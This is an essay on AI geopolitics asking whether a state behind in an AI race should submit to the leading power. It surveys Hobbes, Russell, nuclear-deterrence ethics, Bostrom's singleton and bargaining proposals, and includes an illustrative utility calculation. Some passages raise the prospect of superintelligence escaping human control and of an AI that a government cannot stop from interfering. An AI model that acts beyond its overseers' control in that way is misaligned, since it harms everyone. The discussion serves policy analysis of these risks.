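# Submission to a dominant power as a way to avoid an AI arms race

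## What submission to a dominant power would mean

Submission, or subordination, is a state's acceptance of another state's authority over some or all of its decisions. Weaker states have often submitted to escape a war that they expected to lose. Submission is also one conceivable way out of an artificial intelligence (AI) arms race, in which states speed up AI development at the expense of safety because they fear that a rival will get ahead. If the state behind in AI (the laggard) stopped competing and accepted the authority of the state in front (the leader), the race between them would end.

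Instead of submitting, a laggard can race harder, seek an agreement under which both sides halt or slow down, or try to deter the leader by threatening to sabotage or attack its AI programme if the work goes too far. Most writers treat racing and agreement as the main alternatives. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), for example, argues against racing and for cooperation that includes China, through safety standards, verification and controls on computing power. Few writers on AI defend outright submission, so the case for it has to be put together from political philosophy, the nuclear debates of the Cold War and formal models of races.

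### Why states arm against each other

No authority stands above states to protect them from one another, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states put their own strength first because they cannot count on help from others, even if they have no wish to dominate. But one state's precautions look like threats to other states, a problem known as the security dilemma. If a state buys missiles for its own defence, its neighbour feels less safe and buys some too, and both end up poorer and no more secure.

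*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the dilemma to AI and gives several reasons to expect a severe case. Inspectors cannot count AI capability the way they count planes and missiles, and existing tests measure it badly. Two governments could therefore look at the same facts and each conclude that it would win a war. AI may also improve very fast once AI systems do most AI research (an "intelligence explosion"), which could turn a small lead into a large one before a rival can respond. In the past, fear that a rival would become too strong has driven states to launch preventive attacks.

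In their account, a race risks defeat, war, and loss of control of the AI itself. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new and would harm everyone, including the winner. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, might pursue aims that its makers never intended.

The prize, by contrast, would go to one side. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all other states and keep doing so. Each government weighs a prize it would keep for itself against a risk the whole world shares, so one that counts only its own losses will accept more risk than everyone together would choose. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative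 were to lag behind a rival.

Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes a distinction between an arms race and a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas both sides lose a suicide race as soon as either crosses the finish line. What submission would mean depends largely on which of these AI resembles. In an arms race, a state that stands down gives up its chance at the prize. In a suicide race it has no prize to give up, but standing down helps only if the leader then slows down or stops as well.

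### Degrees of subordination

A dominant power, or hegemon, is a state so much stronger than the others that it can set the main rules they live under. Scholars usually distinguish hegemony, in which the strongest state controls how others behave abroad, from empire, in which it also governs them at home. The extreme case is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that no one can challenge. A state can accept another's authority under a much less extreme arrangement.

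The mildest step is to align policy with the dominant power. The American-led Pax Silica initiative on supply chains for minerals, chips, computing and AI models has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses a draft US State Department letter that Reuters reported on in August 2026. Under the draft, signing is a commitment that members cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. If it did, signatories would lose some freedom to join other groupings, including ones unrelated to China.

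A state goes further when it depends on another's technology. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. The United Arab Emirates traded away some of that control when it became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes this as a deliberate choice to give up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI and heavy investment in infrastructure. Chatham House considers the country a valued partner rather than a vassal, because it had capital and energy to bargain with.

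Under a security guarantee, a weaker state depends partly on a stronger one for its survival. Japan, for example, relies on an American promise to defend it and has built no nuclear weapons.

Letting another state supervise one's AI programme would reach further into domestic affairs, since the supervisor would need some say over laboratories, data centres and research. In 2024, for example, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, proposed that the United States, once sure of winning, should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for joining a regime of non-proliferation and safety rules.

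The last form of submission is to give up statehood, as East Germany did in October 1990 when its territory joined the Federal Republic.

These arrangements differ most in how easily the weaker state can leave them. Brookings uses roughly this test to distinguish dependence from subordination. A country that relies on foreign AI remains autonomous while it has enough domestic capacity, choice of suppliers and bargaining power to change course. Without them, it may keep its formal sovereignty but lose practical control over the systems that run its defence, hospitals and industry. A government can leave a policy forum by sending a letter, but a laggard that closed its AI programme while the leader's continued would find it harder to restart each year.

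### Near-equal rivals and middle powers

The effect of submission also depends on who submits. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the AI world as bipolar, with the United States and China dominant. If either gave way to the other, the contest between governments would end, although companies inside the leading country might keep racing each other. Both states have nuclear weapons, so neither has to accept terms as a defeated country does, and each can demand large concessions for standing down. But once the state that stood down had fallen well behind, it could do little if the leader broke its promises. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot prove that it will not.

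A middle power is a state with real resources but no prospect of matching the United States or China in frontier AI. Its traditional choice is between balancing, which means joining others against the strongest state, and bandwagoning, which means siding with the strongest state. Chatham House lists four courses for such countries in AI, and they fit the old pair only loosely:

- specialising in a part of the supply chain that others need, as the Netherlands does with the machines that print advanced chips;
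- aligning with one superpower, which is bandwagoning;
- sharing resources with other middle powers, a mild form of balancing;
- hedging, as Japan does when it uses American chips and cloud services while paying for Japanese-language models of its own.

Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers against trying to build frontier AI because they would find it very hard to catch up with the United States. It recommends that they keep other sources of leverage, such as factories, robots, chip-making and, for those that have one, a nuclear force able to survive a first strike.

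*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for bandwagoning in a race for superintelligence, where a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that superpower wins. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a ruinous war with its rival. Even then, the middle power has no recourse if the superpower later decides to override its sovereignty.

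Only a near-equal rival could end the race by submitting. When a middle power submits, the race between the superpowers continues, and it may even speed up if the patron gains money, electricity or chip-making equipment from its new ally. Submission by a middle power is therefore mainly a way for it to survive the race.

### The position at the end of 2026

The United States leads in AI. On the index used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the best publicly available model on 3 December 2026 was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. The strongest Chinese competitors include many "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers measure how far these models lag by finding the date when a closed model first performed as well. Raschka measured the lag in general ability, while Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and *How Far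 Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government institute AISI, cover skill in cyber operations, where a lead has the most obvious military use.

| What the researchers compared | Lag behind the closed frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
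| Cyber skills, open-weight models, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | AISI |

AISI had found a wider gap, of 6 to 10 months, through most of 2025. The gap could widen again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. All these figures describe released models. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so neither government can determine the true gap from these figures, and this kind of uncertainty feeds a security dilemma.

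The gap in resources is much wider than the gap in models. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of computing power for AI, in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. American private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025. The reported Chinese figure was $12.4 billion, though Brookings notes that this leaves out much state-directed funding. China's strength lies partly in its number of developers. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the United States has three leading developers and China has a changing group of dozens, all of which a Chinese government that decided to stand down would have to restrain.

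China may not be racing at all. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they think the story of a race comes mostly from American sources. Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has loosened controls on chip sales to China more than once. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, demanding that it submit could start the race that submission is supposed to end.

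The US government and American companies largely control access to the best AI. The government licenses exports of advanced chips, and its rules also cover some equipment that foreign firms make with American technology. It can also restrict the models themselves, as it did briefly in June 2026. Segal warns that the companies could cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or regulation. States can reduce their dependence by using Chinese open-weight models, because no one can recall a model that a user has already downloaded. American firms, in turn, depend on Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips.

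### Three views of what AI will do

Whether a lag of three to seven months could justify giving up any independence depends on what one expects AI to become. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps.

Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They reason that once AI research is automated, the state with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of mere months might be decisive. The leader would then use its AI to develop missile defences that cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, cyberattacks that disable its means of retaliation, and swarms of drones. Eventually it could disarm every other state with little harm to itself. A lagging state that accepts this argument must decide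 soon whether to submit, because it can bargain now but would later have to take whatever terms the winner sets. The argument depends on such an advantage being attainable, which Mateusz doubts, and on the leader's operators keeping control of their AI.

Adherents of the extinction doctrine believe that superintelligence is possible and may come soon, but they expect humanity to lose control of it, with extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result. On this view, submitting to the state that builds it would not protect anyone from that outcome. Submission is worth considering only if the leading state, with no rival close behind, would use the time to make its systems safe or to stop building them.

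Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of human work, perhaps very quickly, but states and economies remain basically the same. No country gains the means to subdue the others. A country that falls behind loses income and influence, as it would in any important industry, and can respond with subsidies, trade deals and training. Submitting to a dominant power would then be far worse for that country than the moderate loss it was trying to avoid.

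Many experts mix these positions, as Amadori and colleagues acknowledge. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has hoped that democracies can turn a lead in AI into a durable advantage, and has also put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. The argument for submission depends on such a mixture. Someone who believes only that the winner would dominate has as much reason to race as to yield, and someone who is sure of extinction wants nobody to build the technology. Submission looks most attractive to someone who thinks that the winner could dominate, that racing makes loss of control more likely, and that a leader without a close rival would take more care.

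Governments may also hold different doctrines about AI. A government that regards AI as an ordinary industry will see no reason to stand down, while its rival keeps racing because it fears what Amadori and colleagues call "utter strategic subordination".

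## The case for accepting another power's rule

The argument for submission is much older than AI. Its supporters hold that life under another's rule, even if unwelcome, is usually better than the disaster that resistance could bring. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version for individuals in the seventeenth century, and several philosophers of the nuclear age applied similar reasoning to states. Most of these philosophers disliked the power they were prepared to live under, and some denied that they were recommending surrender.

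### Hobbes on fear and submission

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), describes people who love their own liberty and like to dominate others. With "no visible power to keep them in awe", they live in a condition of war, because nobody punishes those who break their promises. Each person owns only what he can take, for as long as he can keep it. Hobbes thinks that fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life incline people to peace, and that they can use reason to find terms they could agree on. They escape war by giving one person or assembly enough power to enforce those terms.

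People may choose a ruler because they fear one another, or accept a conqueror's rule because they are at his mercy and fear him. In the chapter *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes argues that submission binds as firmly in the second case as in the first. Fear drives people to promise obedience in both, so if fear cancelled a promise, no government could claim obedience. On this view, a state that submitted under pressure could not use that pressure as grounds for taking back its promise. Whether such a promise also makes the ruler legitimate is a separate question.

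Hobbes was mainly concerned with civil war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell extended his argument to states, as Lippincott (1990) shows in *Russell's leviathan*. Russell wrote in 1945 that every valid argument Hobbes gave for government was equally valid for international government. In 1929 he had compared nations to feudal barons, who fought each other until kings forced them to obey. Alan Ryan, who wrote a book on Russell's politics, objected that this does not explain how people trapped in a war of all against all could get out of it, or show that they would do more than trade one danger for a worse one. A state considering submission to an AI leader faces the second difficulty in particular, since it would be handing power to the rival it fears.

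### Russell, from American supremacy to the dispute with Hook

Russell first applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons in August 1945, in *The Bomb and Civilization* (Russell, 1945). He wanted an international authority to control all uranium and have the sole power to make atomic bombs, but he feared that this was Utopian because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would give up its means of destroying the other. He thought it less desirable but more practical for the United States, while it alone had the bomb, to insist that every other country either disarm or join it in a close military alliance. Enforcing this might take one or two short wars. Russell judged the result "preferable to the total obliteration of civilized life", though he doubted that Washington was imperialistic enough to try.

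Russell was asking other countries to submit to a power he found tolerable, and he was much less willing to accept a bad one. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, quotes an article of October 1945 in which Russell preferred "all the chaos" of atomic war to universal domination by a government like the Nazis'. Over the next three years Russell repeatedly proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He reasoned that a short war in which only one side had atomic bombs would be a lesser evil than a later war in which both had them. Lackey treats this as little different from a call for preventive war. *Russell and Preventive War* puts more weight on the fact that the threat was conditional, since Russell thought it highly probable that Moscow would give way.

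The plan also assumed that the United States could win quickly, but Lackey points out that it had 13 atomic bombs in 1947 and no more than 50 in 1948, and that not one American bomber completed its mission as planned in a mock raid on Dayton, Ohio, that year. Lackey thinks a war would have ended with a massacre in Russia and a Soviet occupation of Western Europe. Russell did not know the size of the stockpile, which was one of the best-kept secrets of the period. Governments could misjudge a lead in AI in the same way.

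By 1958 both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and Russell had reversed his earlier view, now holding that even communist domination would be better than nuclear war. That year, the US Senate voted against paying for studies of surrender, and the American philosopher Sidney Hook attacked Russell's view in the magazine *The New Leader*. Hook's first article appeared in April, and, according to the catalogue of the Russell Archives, the magazine printed Russell's "Freedom to Survive" alongside Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats" in July. In a later note, also in the Russell Archives, Russell wrote that the quarrel was about "whether the extermination of mankind would be better or worse than a communist victory".

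Russell was judging which outcome was worse, but the policy he advocated was negotiation. In *Bertrand Russell on Negotiations*, a letter to *The New Republic* that January, Russell (1958) called first for agreements to stop hydrogen bomb tests and the constant flights of nuclear-armed planes. He also wanted the superpowers to keep the bomb from spreading to other countries, and was willing for Britain to give up its own as part of the bargain.

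Critics accused Bertrand Russell of inconsistency. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), he answered that his aim had always been to prevent a war in which both sides could cause a worldwide disaster. He compared his change of approach to that of a passenger who leaves a broken-down train and continues to the same destination by other means.

That explains why he changed his method, but not why he changed his ranking. He probably changed the ranking because the possible catastrophe had become worse. In 1945 Russell expected an atomic war to wipe out the large cities and leave small farming communities living as people did in the Dark Ages. In 1958 he was weighing domination against human extinction, so he could prefer communist rule without thinking any better of it than before.

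### The philosophers of deterrence

In the 1980s, philosophers tried to make the comparison more exact. Douglas Lackey argued in 1982 that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. He argued as a utilitarian, judging policies by their total effect on people's welfare. *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985) summarises the calculation. A nuclear war would probably be two-sided if the United States kept its deterrent, but would most likely be a one-sided Soviet attack if it disarmed. Lackey estimated that a two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people, so deterrence would save lives only if it made nuclear war more than fifteen times less likely. If a disarmed America faced a 15 percent risk of attack, for example, deterrence would have to keep the risk of a two-sided war below 1 percent. Lackey did not believe it was that effective.

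This calculation counts only deaths. Lackey acknowledged that many people also worried about nuclear blackmail, which he addressed elsewhere. He also had an objection that did not depend on casualty counts. The states that practised deterrence held about a third of the world's population, but their policy endangered everyone, and countries without nuclear weapons could not impose a similar risk in return. The same objection would apply to an AI race between two countries.

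Gregory Kavka, one of Lackey's critics, counted both nuclear war and Soviet domination as disasters. His Disaster Avoidance Principle holds that when people can rank dangers by size and likelihood but cannot put reliable numbers on them, it is rational to choose the policy with the lowest chance of any disaster. He thought nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament, so he favoured deterrence, even though nuclear war would be the worse disaster.

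McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, found a gap in this reasoning. Both policies carry some risk of war and some risk of domination, so Kavka had to compare the two totals. This also required him to assume that war after disarmament would be at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan doubted this because a disarmed America could not launch a first strike and would give the Soviet Union little reason to launch one, while supporters of deterrence themselves kept warning that the Soviet Union might coerce the West.

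McMahan proposed a different rule. A policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a much less bad outcome more likely, as long as the second change is not significantly larger than the first and there are no other serious costs. The rule favours disarmament only if domination really is much less bad than war. McMahan gave several reasons for thinking so:

- Most people in the Soviet bloc seemed to find their lives worth living, and most people in the West probably would too.
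- A country wrecked by nuclear war would probably become authoritarian anyway, so its survivors would lose the freedoms that they had fought for.
- For people in many poorer countries, some of them already under American domination, life in a Soviet-led world might be no worse than it was.
- A large nuclear war could prevent future generations from existing, whereas domination would only change the conditions in which they lived.

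McMahan spent longest on future generations. He drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit's point that a change as large as Soviet rule would affect who met whom and when they had children. Eventually, everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If their lives were worth living, they could not say that Soviet rule had made them worse off. The objection to domination would then have to be that it made the world as a whole worse, and by that standard McMahan thought it mattered more that future people existed than that they were free from domination. His argument assumes that there is a moral reason to create happy lives, which many philosophers reject. He also gave reasons that do not depend on this assumption, such as the value of letting human culture continue.

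McMahan made a point very close to the argument about AI. He wrote that under deterrence, each side pushes ahead with research because it fears the other will make a discovery that gives it "a decisive strategic advantage". If the United States disarmed, the competition would slow because one of the two main competitors would have left it. But McMahan wanted the United States to defend itself with stronger conventional forces, and perhaps conscription and a militia, rather than submit. A country that gave up its AI programme could likewise keep its army, although the army might be of little use against a superintelligent opponent.

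John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued for disarmament on different grounds in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). All three were Catholic philosophers who held that no good result can justify intentionally killing innocent people. According to the New York Review of Books, they argued that Western deterrence worked by threatening Soviet cities, and that governments could not excuse the threat as a bluff because the submarine crews and others who would launch the missiles had to be genuinely willing to do it. They concluded that Western states had to disarm immediately, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, because it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. Grisez had already written in *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence* that nothing the Soviet Union might do could justify keeping the deterrent.

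The three philosophers expected that Western countries would, at best, share the position of Finland, which kept its independence but had to defer to Moscow. At worst, they would be ruled like Poland or Czechoslovakia. A hostile review, Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*, called their argument a Catholic case for surrender. But the book does not claim that domination would be the lesser evil. "We have not held that it is better to be Red than dead", the philosophers wrote. They thought the duty held whichever outcome was worse.

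In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka accepted that an intention to retaliate might look evil if retaliation itself would be wrong. But he argued that the intention may prevent a terrible crime "without actually harming anyone", provided that deterrence works.

The argument of Finnis and his colleagues applies to AI only in a limited way. A government that races to build AI risks people's lives but does not normally intend to kill them. The prohibition would apply to a state that protected its independence by threatening cities, as a state behind in the race might if it relied on nuclear weapons to hold off the leader. Anyone who argues that a state should give up the race itself still has to weigh outcomes and probabilities, as Lackey and McMahan did.

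### Why a single authority could end arms races

The nuclear philosophers mainly asked whether domination would be bearable. Bostrom adds a reason to think that rule by one authority could have benefits of its own. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as an authority that controls the main features of its territory, such as taxation and the allocation of land. A singleton could be a democratic world republic as well as a world dictatorship.

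All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. An arms race is one such problem, and a singleton could order everyone to stop and punish any cheating. Bostrom notes that arms races are expensive even when they do not lead to war. He also thinks a singleton could prevent a wasteful rush to colonise space and stop competition from gradually pushing humanity into a way of life that nobody would have chosen.

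Bostrom treats these as reasons to favour a singleton "of a good type", and he does not advise any state to submit to another. He warns that creating one by force could be dangerous while other powers are still strong. A supporter of submission can answer that a state removes much of that danger by standing down voluntarily. But Bostrom also fears that whoever first gains superintelligence might harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources, and he suggests that a singleton set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. That is a reason to build a common authority early, but a state that simply gave way to the leader might get the unequal outcome Bostrom wanted to avoid.

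### Comparing subjection with catastrophe

A simple calculation shows how these judgements fit together. Suppose that a lagging state values independence at 1, life under the dominant power at *v*, and catastrophe, meaning a ruinous war or loss of control of AI, at 0. If the state races, it faces a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and if it avoids one, it has an even chance of ending up independent or in subjection. If it submits, the leader's own AI programme still carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and otherwise the state lives in subjection. These numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

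Racing is then worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*), or 0.4 + 0.4*v*, and submission is worth 0.9*v*. Submission is therefore better only if *v* is above 0.8, which means the state would have to regard subjection as nearly as good as independence. If racing carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, however, it is worth only 0.25 + 0.25*v*, and submission is better whenever *v* is above about 0.38.

| Risk of catastrophe if the state races | Risk if it submits | Chance of independence if it races and avoids catastrophe | Submission is better if *v* is above |
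|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 0.38 |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 0.62 |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 1.00 |

The third row describes a state that would probably lose the race. It has less independence to give up, so it can accept a worse ruler. In the last row, standing down does not reduce the risk, so submission could be better only if the state preferred subjection to independence.

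Winning the race may also be worth less than the calculation assumes. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what the United States would do if it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in every area, a year or two before China. The United States could try to cripple the Chinese programme by hacking, threaten air strikes, share the technology, or enjoy faster growth until China caught up. Unless the winner is willing to take drastic action, it soon faces a rival that also has AGI. Such a brief lead makes racing less valuable, but it also casts doubt on whether the country behind would need to submit.

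McMahan and Hook would put very different values on *v*. Anyone who counts future generations, as McMahan does, will see extinction as vastly worse than anything short of it. The gap between independence and subjection looks small by comparison, so *v* is close to 1. But a person who thinks that some kinds of subjection are worse than extinction must give them a value below 0, and then no reduction in the risk of catastrophe could make submission worthwhile.

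### The objection that yielding invites threats

Hook's (1962) main complaint was that a country that gave up its freedom for safety might end up with neither, leaving the West "both Red and Dead". He imagined a communist government that was the only one left with nuclear weapons. It could order a conquered country to hand over its resistance movement, and threaten to destroy any community that sheltered the fighters. People who had disarmed because they could not survive a nuclear attack would have the same reason to obey this order, and the next one. In the calculation, submitting does not fix *v*, because the ruler can lower it later, when the state is less able to object.

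Hook also rejected the choice between war and surrender as "patently absurd". He thought the balance of terror could continue until both sides agreed to disarm under inspection, and that it was dogmatic to assume a nuclear war would end all life. McMahan claimed only that disarmament was better than American policy at the time, and he conceded that a small arsenal meant solely to deter nuclear attack might be better than either. The calculation above also compares only submission and racing, and leaves out a joint halt.

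The game of Chicken, which Russell used to describe the Cold War, makes Hook's worry about threats more precise. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve is disgraced. Lackey lists the outcomes for each driver from best to worst: he holds firm while the other swerves, both swerve, he swerves alone, or they crash. A driver who is sure the other will not swerve should swerve. But if the other driver knows this, he has every reason to keep going straight. A government that openly prefers subjection to catastrophe gives its rival the same incentive. In an AI race, the rival might even speed up in the hope of becoming the power that others submit to.

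McMahan accepted that disarmament might significantly increase the risk of nuclear blackmail, but he argued that the blackmailer would still face serious consequences. The United States would probably try to rearm, and other frightened countries might build nuclear weapons of their own. Even if the threats worked, the Soviet Union would have to govern a huge and hostile population. Lackey made a related point using a 1915 essay by Russell, in which England disbands its army and resists a German occupation by refusing to cooperate. The Germans could collect the country's rents but could hardly exploit its people. By 1940 Russell himself had decided that such methods would not work against the Nazis. Lackey thought the methods had a better chance if the country kept conventional forces.

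These replies are weaker when applied to AI. A country can rebuild a nuclear arsenal from knowledge it already has, but an AI programme that has been shut down gets harder to restart each year. Russell's plan was plausible because occupiers have always needed local officials, police and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A state with very capable AI might need far fewer of them. McMahan's point about frightened neighbours still holds if other countries can build advanced AI, but then one state's submission would not have ended the race.

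### The objection that subjection could last for ever

McMahan argued that Soviet rule was preferable to extinction, partly because it "could not be expected to last forever". The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also doubted that Soviet power would last, and doubted that the Soviets, who were struggling with Poland, would want to administer the richer countries of the West. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 supports both of them.

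Rule backed by advanced AI might not end that way. Bostrom argues that a singleton could be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop any challenge from within. He says the damage a bad government does is normally limited because other states overtake it or intervene, its people leave, new technology reaches it from abroad, and more successful societies give reformers an example to follow. None of these would work against a bad singleton, because there would be nowhere outside it.

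One answer is that subjection, unlike extinction, might end. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a state values permanent subjection at 0.2 and a period of subjection that eventually ends at 0.9. If it thinks the two equally likely, *v* is 0.55. That is enough to justify submission when racing carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, but not when it carries a 20 percent risk. Bostrom offers the more hopeful answer that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it so that they could learn from one another's mistakes, though that would depend on the ruler's choice.

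Supporters of submission can also point out that a state that races and loses may fall permanently under the same power anyway, and on worse terms. The prospect of permanent rule therefore makes both choices worse, but it counts more heavily against submission, which gives up the chance of escape that racing offers.

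## The case for standing down in return for guarantees and benefits

The nuclear philosophers mostly took the terms of submission as given and asked whether people could bear them. A state that has not yet lost can bargain over them. It can offer to stop competing in AI, or to follow another state's rules, and in return ask for access to the technology, protection from attack and a promise of non-interference. The case for such a deal depends on how much the weaker state can get and whether the stronger state will keep providing it.

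### Order in exchange for compliance

The political scientist David Lake set out a general theory of such bargains in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). Lake agrees that there is no world government, but argues that some states hold authority over others, based on an exchange. The dominant state provides order, for example by defending the weaker state and keeping trade flowing. In return, the weaker state accepts the dominant state's right to command it on certain matters, and obeys. Each keeps to the bargain as long as it gains more by staying than by leaving.

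Authority of this kind comes in degrees, and it can cover security without covering the economy. One state might only agree not to ally with the dominant power's rivals, while another hands over its whole defence and becomes a protectorate. Lake measured countries' subordination to the United States in security by the American troops on their soil and the alliances they had formed without the United States. He measured economic subordination by their dependence on American trade and whether they tied their currencies to the dollar. More subordinate countries tended to spend a smaller share of their income on defence, to trade more openly and to join American-led wars more often. Lower defence spending fits the idea of an exchange, although a country with few enemies might spend little on defence whatever its relations with the United States.

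A dominant state also uses force or sanctions against subordinates that overstep the limits it has set. The United States did so in 1965, when it sent troops into the Dominican Republic because it feared a communist takeover. But a dominant state has to restrain itself too, since few states would willingly obey a power that might later take whatever it wanted.

In AI, the weaker state might close its most advanced programme, enforce the stronger state's export controls or admit its inspectors. Lake's theory suggests that the stronger state might honour such a deal for decades because it would still need the weaker state's compliance. During the Cold War, the United States needed bases, markets and allied soldiers. But a state whose AI could design its weapons, run its factories and fight its wars might need none of these, and the weaker state could then rely only on the stronger state's earlier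 promises.

### Offers to a rival

Aschenbrenner's 2024 proposal is the clearest offer to a near-equal rival. He did not think that the United States and China could agree to limit AI while the race was close, because whichever side secretly broke the agreement might gain a decisive advantage within months. He argued that the United States and its democratic allies should therefore build a long lead first. With a lead of two years instead of two months, they could pause for perhaps six months during an intelligence explosion to make their systems safe. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits. China would accept because it could no longer win, and the United States would make the offer to avoid a last-ditch attempt to sabotage its programme.

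Aschenbrenner models his proposal on nuclear policy, in which the United States helped other countries use nuclear energy peacefully if they agreed not to build bombs. That policy is a weak precedent for a deal with China. Most of the countries that renounced the bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had never had one. The Soviet Union, the only near-equal rival of the United States, helped write the treaty and kept its arsenal.

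Timing is also a problem. China has little reason to sign while it could still win the race. As its chances fade, it may see its last opportunity to attack, and once they are gone, it cannot punish the United States for breaking a promise. Aschenbrenner warns that whoever controlled superintelligence would be strongly tempted to use it to crush any opposition. He hopes the American constitutional tradition would prevent this, and the Chinese government would have to rely on the same tradition for its survival.

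In the same year, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a coalition of democracies. Its members would gain a lead in AI by securing their chip supplies, developing AI quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to become militarily superior and offer its benefits to countries that supported their efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they too would be better off if they stopped competing and took the benefits.

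Aschenbrenner's offer would leave China's government alone at home, but Amodei's coalition would ask its supporters to help spread democracy, which the Chinese Communist Party could hardly do without endangering its own rule. Smaller states could accept that condition much more easily, especially those that were already democracies.

Amodei's later essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, discussed in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed any further, China could pull ahead, and Amodei thinks it could then dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Measured by released models, the American lead is roughly three to seven months. If China stood down, Amodei's limit would no longer apply, so on his reasoning a Chinese withdrawal would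 be worth a great deal to the United States, and Beijing could ask for a lot in return.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. One country could be ahead in cyberattacks and behind in robotics or manufacturing, so a lead matters only where it changes what one side can do to the other. A very large American lead might not be safe either, because Beijing might think it was running out of time to act. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, or disrupt the American effort, if they believed US companies were close to AGI.

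Bauschard also objects that Amodei warns AI could escape human control, yet assumes when he discusses China that AI will keep obeying governments. If a government lost control of its AI, any promise of non-interference it had made in a bargain would be worth very little, because it could not stop the AI from interfering.

### What a middle power can bargain with

A middle power cannot end the race by standing down, so it has less to offer in return for guarantees and benefits. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that what a middle power should do depends on how AI develops, especially the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small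 premium gives four possible worlds, which the paper calls Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. A few companies build systems that nobody else can copy, partly because they have learned to block distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. As models gain stronger cyber and military abilities, security agencies press for limits on who may use them. Allied governments might negotiate access for their agencies, but the public would lose the most powerful systems. Winter-Levy and colleagues advise some middle powers to make the United States reluctant to cut them off, either by finding a position in the supply chain or by creating some other form of interdependence.

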